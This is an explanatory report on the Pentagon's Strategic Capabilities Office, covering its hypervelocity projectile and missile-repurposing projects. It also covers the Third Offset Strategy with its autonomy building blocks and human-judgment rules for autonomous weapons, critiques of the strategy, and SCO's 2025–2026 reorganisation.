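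The first interception came on 3 September 2020 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The target was a BQM-167 drone standing in for a Russian cruise missile. An Army howitzer and a Navy deck gun fired projectiles during the demonstration, according to Task & Purpose. Dahlgren, in *Air Force Intercepts Missile with Hypervelocity Projectile*, calls the result a first for the services. Roper, whose Air Force was running the event, said, "Tanks shooting down cruise missiles is awesome." The test is good evidence that a shell can hit a cruise missile, but hitting one drone on a test range could not establish SCO's larger claim that such shells could defend cheaply against big raids.

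The Navy nevertheless ended its work on the projectile in its fiscal 2022 budget request, saving $5.9 million, and paused the railgun the same year. It said it would reconsider the projectile once SCO had finished its own demonstrations. SCO continued, requesting $108 million, $94 million and $165 million over the next three years. Congress cut the last request heavily, and SCO's part of the work ended in the fiscal 2026 request.

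By then the Navy had returned to the idea. Its ships in the Red Sea had been firing missiles that cost about $2 million each to defend against attacks by the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen. During deployments there in August 2024 and April 2025, the destroyer USS Jason Dunham tested the projectile from its deck gun. Laser Wars reports that Navy leaders told Congress the projectile and three other systems could defeat medium-sized drones more cheaply. They were still deciding which of the four to deploy.

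The Army has gone further with the Multi-Domain Artillery Cannon System. In December 2024 it chose the defence company BAE Systems to build the weapon (Defense Daily, *Army Taps BAE To Develop Multi-Domain Artillery Cannon, Hypervelocity Projectiles*). The contract calls for eight cannons and at least 144 projectiles by the end of fiscal 2027, and soldiers are to test them the following year. BAE showed the system at an Army trade show in October 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *BAE Systems unveils new layered air-defense system*). The ammunition order is small for a weapon whose selling point is volume. 144 rounds would be enough for six missiles at 22 rounds per target, or 20 missiles at seven rounds per target.

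The Army's cannon comes directly from SCO's work but loses much of the project's original advantage. Carter had presented the project as a way to avoid buying new platforms, since the Army already had hundreds of Paladins. Sabio later acknowledged that each howitzer would need a longer barrel, which the Army was developing under its Extended Range Cannon Artillery programme. The Army cancelled that programme in 2024. Barrel wear was one of its problems, and Lieutenant General Robert Rasch, who led the office developing the new cannon, told Defense News that SCO had reused some of the programme's parts with changes to reduce the wear. He also expected less strain because air defence does not involve firing long volleys.

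Rasch still planned to put the gun on the Paladin's chassis. About two months later, the Army's notice described a new wheeled howitzer. The Army has since requested no new Paladins for fiscal 2027 and told lawmakers it wants lighter guns, according to Janes. It plans to spend about $646 million on the cannon system over three years. The projectile and the research come from SCO's project, but the gun and the radar are new purchases.

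### Missiles turned against ships

Two other projects made public in 2016 each aimed to let an existing missile hit ships. The Standard Missile-6 was the easier case because it needed only new software. As an air-defence missile, it already had a radar seeker that could follow a moving object, and it was already aboard ships with the radars and launchers to use it. The missile is still in production, and the Department of War's *FY2027 Weapons* lists about $1.26 billion for it in fiscal 2027, although that money pays for air defence as well as attacks on ships.

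The Army Tactical Missile System (ATACMS) is a ballistic missile that the Army fires from a truck at fixed targets on land. A ship may move several kilometres before the missile arrives, so the missile has to search for it at the end of its flight. In late 2016 Carter said SCO was adding an existing seeker so that ATACMS could hit moving ships up to 300 km from shore, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. This would have let Army units on a coast or an island threaten a fleet.

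Roper had told the Senate that these changes were riskier than the ones SCO made to the Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile, whose anti-ship version had gone straight into the 2017 budget. ATACMS would need a prototype first. In January 2018, Breaking Defense described SCO as still trying to make it work. The Army has since put its money into a successor, the Precision Strike Missile, with about $2.2 billion listed for fiscal 2027. That missile is in production but missed its fielding date, according to GAO, Congress's auditing agency. The spending suggests that the Army preferred a new missile to an improved old one, a risk for any repurposing project that takes several years.

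For the two missiles, software changes were quick and hardware changes were slow, but that difference does not fully explain the delay with the deck gun. A destroyer's five-inch gun can fire the hypervelocity projectile without modification, yet the Navy was still evaluating the combination nine years after Carter's speech. According to the Congressional Research Service, engineers first had to connect the projectile to the ship's combat system, which tracks targets and directs weapons. The Standard Missile-6 already had that connection, and it was quick to convert because the ship, launcher, radar and crew could all stay as they were.

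## The Third Offset Strategy and the office's place in it

The Pentagon counted SCO as part of the Third Offset Strategy, which was about artificial intelligence and autonomy, because the office would use existing weapons to hold off China and Russia while researchers built new ones. SCO's quickest success, for example, was a software change to a missile the Navy already had.

### Two earlier offsets

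An offset strategy is a way of competing with a larger force without matching it soldier for soldier. In *Third Offset Technology Strategy*, Stephen Welby (2016), then the Pentagon's assistant secretary for research and engineering, told the Senate that the aim is to move the competition to an area where one's own side has an advantage it can keep. He cited two precedents from the Cold War.

Bob Work described both in an interview with Manea (2018), *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence*. In the 1950s President Eisenhower asked how many infantry divisions it would take to deter a Soviet-led invasion of Western Europe, and was told about 90, far more than the country would pay for in peacetime. Eisenhower instead armed a much smaller force with battlefield nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. In response, Soviet planners designed an attack in successive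 waves to push a fast-moving force deep behind NATO's lines before NATO could decide to use its nuclear weapons.

By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear arms, so the American nuclear threat was no longer credible. The Pentagon turned to stealth aircraft and to guided weapons linked with long-range sensors, which could find and destroy tank formations well before they reached the front. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested the idea in a programme called Assault Breaker. According to Work, a Soviet war game in 1979 suggested that such a network would break up an invasion. In 1984 the head of the Soviet General Staff, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, judged that these weapons could have roughly the same effect on the battlefield as tactical nuclear weapons.

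Historians at the RAND Corporation are less sure of this story. In *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021) point out that the Soviets never invaded, so nobody can prove that either offset worked. They add that the labels "First Offset" and "Second Offset" were largely applied afterwards, and that Work's team knew the value of a good historical story. The second label has some basis in the period. Defense Secretary Harold Brown spoke of an "offset strategy" in the late 1970s and used the word "offset" 15 times in one annual report, according to *Beyond the Third Offset*, an article by Hasik (2018), a professor at the Pentagon's National Defense University. Work's best evidence is the Soviet reaction, since deterrence depends on what the opponent believes, but he was also the new strategy's chief advocate.

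### Hagel's announcement and Work's five building blocks

Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the Third Offset Strategy on 15 November 2014 as part of the Defense Innovation Initiative. Bob Work, who had become his deputy that year, did most to make it happen. He created two groups to push the ideas through the department, the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel and the so-called Breakfast Club. When Carter replaced Hagel in early 2015, he kept both Work and the strategy. After a colleague called it "Bob Work's Third Offset Strategy", Work joked that "it will be a failure" if people remembered it that way.

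Work wanted a third offset because Russia and China had copied the previous one. Each had built its own network of sensors and guided missiles and would be fighting close to home, while American forces would have to cross an ocean. Work thought artificial intelligence could restore the advantage, based partly on a study of autonomy by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers. By his account, the board's members believed the technology was at a turning point but admitted that "we can't prove it".

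In November 2015 he listed five building blocks, which the Department of Defense transcript records:

1. Learning machines would respond to attacks that come too fast for people, such as a cyberattack or a missile arriving at six times the speed of sound.
2. In human-machine collaboration, a computer would help a person decide. Work's example was the F-35 fighter, which combines data from many sensors and displays the result inside the pilot's helmet.
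3. Assisted human operations would give individual troops wearable electronics and combat apps.
4. In human-machine combat teaming, crewed and uncrewed vehicles would fight together. The Army was already pairing Apache helicopters with Gray Eagle drones.
5. Autonomous weapons came last, and Work gave no details. Welby told the Senate the following April that such weapons would coordinate with one another and withstand hacking and jamming.

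Officials described the last item inconsistently. Work called these weapons "autonomous" in 2015, Welby called them "semi-autonomous" in testimony five months later, and Work, by then out of office, called them "autonomous" again in 2018. The difference matters because a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that a person has selected.

### People, machines and the use of force

Work's central claim was that people helped by machines would beat either people or machines alone. His evidence came from chess. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but Work thought a 2005 tournament mattered more, where two amateurs with three personal computers beat a field of grandmasters and supercomputers. He also expected authoritarian governments to see their own people as the weak point and automate everything. In Breaking Defense's *Will US Pursue ‘Enhanced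 Human Ops?’ DepSecDef Wonders*, he says the Soviets had planned a fully automated version of their own strike network.

The chess example is less convincing now, because chess programs have become so strong that a human partner adds very little. Work's better argument was that algorithms learn from old data while an enemy keeps changing strategy, so a person may notice sooner that the old patterns no longer apply. This is plausible, and war is much less orderly than chess, but he offered no military test of it. He also made exceptions for cyber defence, electronic warfare and missile defence, where he told Manea the United States would let machines make some decisions themselves.

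Work was firmer on lethal force, saying that only humans should decide when to use it. The Pentagon's written rule is looser. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to make sure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. The department kept the phrase when it revised the directive in January 2023, as CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted. The directive also exempts unarmed vehicles, so it would cover a robot boat with a machine gun but not a Perdix swarm searching a valley.

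The Pentagon has never clearly defined "appropriate", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the phrase into law and partly define it. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The bill would also forbid using artificial intelligence in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee chose the Pentagon's operational test office to check that the weapons work against an adaptive enemy, though the Pentagon had just proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

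### Where SCO fitted

SCO was two years older than the strategy, and Carter's prepared remarks of 2 February 2016 do not use the phrase "Third Offset". Pentagon leaders made the office part of the strategy later, although Work dated the thinking behind the strategy to SCO's creation. He divided the effort by time horizon. SCO asked what the existing force could do within the current five-year budget plan, spending reviews covered the next ten years or so, and a research planning programme looked 20 or 30 years ahead. Work said the three reached the same conclusions 70 to 75% of the time, which gave him confidence in the direction.

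Roper told the Senate that SCO was trying to buy time for future systems, partly because of the services' budgets. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Strategy and Implementation of the Department* (2016), he explained that a service short of money protects the forces that might have to fight tonight and cuts innovation first. If its old weapons stay useful for longer, it can spend more on new ones.

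Neither Work nor Roper sorted SCO's projects by building block, but the public descriptions allow a rough match.

| Project | Nearest building block | Part played by autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Perdix drones | Human-machine combat teaming | The drones divided up a task that a person had set |
| Sea Mob boats | Human-machine combat teaming | The boats steered themselves and chose positions from a shared picture |
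| Bomb navigation kit | Autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons, in part | The bomb would find its way without satellite signals, but not coordinate with other bombs as far as is known |
| Arsenal plane | None clearly | Little, since the idea was to link two existing types of aircraft |
| Missile-defence guns | None clearly | Little, since the new element was a guided shell for existing guns |
| Anti-ship Standard Missile-6 and ATACMS | None clearly | Little, since the missiles were old and only the target was new |

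Only the drones and boats depended on the kind of autonomy Work described. The guns addressed one of Work's main worries, fast incoming missiles, but with cheaper ammunition instead of learning machines. Roper was cautious about artificial intelligence. At the conference Pellerin covered, he said he could imagine simple systems doing simple tasks "in a predictable way". He also thought the Pentagon was about a decade behind in handling data, which learning machines need.

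### What the 2017 budget paid for

Carter told the Senate that the fiscal 2017 budget included more than $3.6 billion for the advanced capabilities the strategy called for, and the five-year plan $18 billion. The 2017 figure was about 0.6% of the defence budget. If counted in full, SCO's $902 million request would have made up a quarter of the $3.6 billion, but Welby's testimony does not show how much of the request that total included.

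Because many of the programmes were secret, Welby divided the $18 billion only into broad categories. Weapons for air combat and for striking ships and land targets would get more than $3 billion, and submarines and other undersea systems would also get more than $3 billion. Nearly $3 billion, about a sixth of the total, was for human-machine teaming, which Work called "the big idea", and for replacing complex systems with groups of cheaper ones. Cyber and electronic warfare would get more than $1.7 billion. War games and demonstrations would get about $500 million, as would protecting bases and forces from missile attack. These amounts add up to roughly $12 billion, which leaves about a third of the total unexplained.

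In December 2015, Work had given a much higher figure of $12 billion to $15 billion "in the '17 budget" for war games, experiments and demonstrations. He may have been thinking of the whole five-year plan.

Senator Deb Fischer, who chaired the April 2016 hearing, said that officials tended to speak about the strategy in abstractions, and asked Welby for the spending on each programme. He promised details but warned that some were classified. He also told her that the strategy was not a document. Arati Prabhakar, the head of DARPA, said the strategy had not significantly changed how her agency started programmes, but she thought the services were now more willing to take on technology meant for a war with a major power. Prototypes often fail at the stage when a service has to take them on.

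### Doubts about the strategy

Hasik's main objection was that autonomy and artificial intelligence might not favour the United States for long. America's Cold War opponents were closed societies, whereas China is part of the world economy and can get the same commercial technology. Companies now do much of the best work in the field, for far larger rewards than the Pentagon can offer.

Work had conceded much of this from the start. He did not expect "an enduring 40-year advantage", and he compared the situation to the interwar years, when many countries had aircraft, tanks and radios and the advantage went to whoever combined them best. He did not mind "fast followers" as long as the United States stayed in front. This is a reasonable answer, but it means the country must compete continually instead of relying on a lead that lasts for decades, and it can stay ahead only if it gets new weapons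 to its troops quickly.

Hasik also raised a problem that staying ahead would not solve. An American force in Asia depends on ports, airbases, cargo ships and aircraft carriers, all large and valuable targets. If intelligent weapons become good at destroying concentrated forces, and China has them too, China could end up offsetting the United States. Hasik suggested that a distant blockade of China's sea trade might be cheaper and safer than fighting near its coast. He viewed SCO's reuse of old weapons more favorably. He thought its plan for Army missiles that could hit ships might help such a blockade without being technically demanding, though the ATACMS conversion turned out to be slower than that implies.

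He also thought the Pentagon had neglected organisation and doctrine. Work always insisted that the strategy was about more than technology. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry*, he names a new joint centre for space operations as its first organisational product. This was a small result for a strategy meant to change how the whole force fights.

The Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* (2017) reports a wider range of complaints. Some analysts thought slow procurement would hold back any new technology. Others thought the strategy lacked priorities and offered one remedy for every defence problem, and a few called it an excuse to spend more. The last charge is weak, because Carter's research and development request was less than 1% above the previous year's budget after inflation. The complaint about procurement is more serious,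 because Work's case depended so much on speed. The briefing's questions for Congress included how to move prototypes into use sooner and how to divide authority between the Pentagon's leaders and the services.

Gentile and colleagues, writing four years later, thought it too early to say whether the strategy had offset Chinese and Russian advances. They found that it had brought the Pentagon closer to Silicon Valley and had got its ideas into the 2018 National Defense Strategy, the department's main planning document. Although the Pentagon's own history office sponsored the study, the verdict is not very favorable, because offsetting those advances was the aim that gave the strategy its name. The other successes are also hard to credit to Work alone, since China's military growth and Russia's actions in Ukraine would have pushed any administration towards the same concerns. The historians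 acknowledge this and describe the Third Offset as a significant contributor to the change in thinking, though perhaps not its direct cause.

### After the label

The name "Third Offset" soon fell out of use. Robert Work stayed on for the first months of the Trump administration and left in mid-2017, the year his two groups wound down. The new defense secretary, James Mattis, talked about innovation but did not use the term. The initiative had ended by the time the 2018 strategy adopted many of its ideas.

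SCO survived, but the Pentagon has not settled who should supervise it. This matters because the office relies on senior leaders' support. The defence act for fiscal 2020 gave the deputy secretary of defense a legal role in overseeing SCO. On 6 January 2025, two weeks before the Biden administration ended, the Pentagon made SCO's director a principal staff assistant, a status for officials who answer directly to the secretary or deputy secretary.

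Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled that status a year later. In the Department of War memo *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (9 January 2026), he complained of "a tangle of overlapping organizations" and put six of them, including SCO and DARPA, under a single chief technology officer. The department's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* identifies that officer as Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

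The memo left SCO's purpose much as Carter had conceived it. Its job is still to find disruptive uses for existing systems and near-term technology, and Hegseth described it as "operator-facing, classified, and quick-reaction". Michael supervises its planning and budget, but the 2020 act still applies, so SCO's director has to coordinate with both him and the deputy secretary. Hegseth also ordered officials to prepare to make SCO a Field Activity, a more durable status that requires a certification to Congress. Each year Michael is to review whether SCO and the other five organisations merit their place.

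The arrangement may not last. The same memo put the Defense Innovation Unit under Michael, but by October its new head, Travis Metz, was to report directly to Hegseth, according to a source in Vincent's (2026) *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’*. No similar change at SCO has become public.

Hegseth has been building a separate structure for uncrewed weapons. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that by early July 2026 he had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. On 30 September he announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. The draft Senate bill from June would also require a command for robotics and autonomous systems.

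The new command's mission resembles some of the 2016 plans. Welby had wanted many low-cost systems that work together, and the command is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". But there is no evidence that the command grew out of SCO or the Third Offset. Hegseth's historical example was the English longbows at Agincourt rather than the Cold War. He is also starting with the organisation, which Hasik thought Work had neglected.

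Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November gives the command until 1 October 2027 to begin initial operations. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if legislation does not pass.
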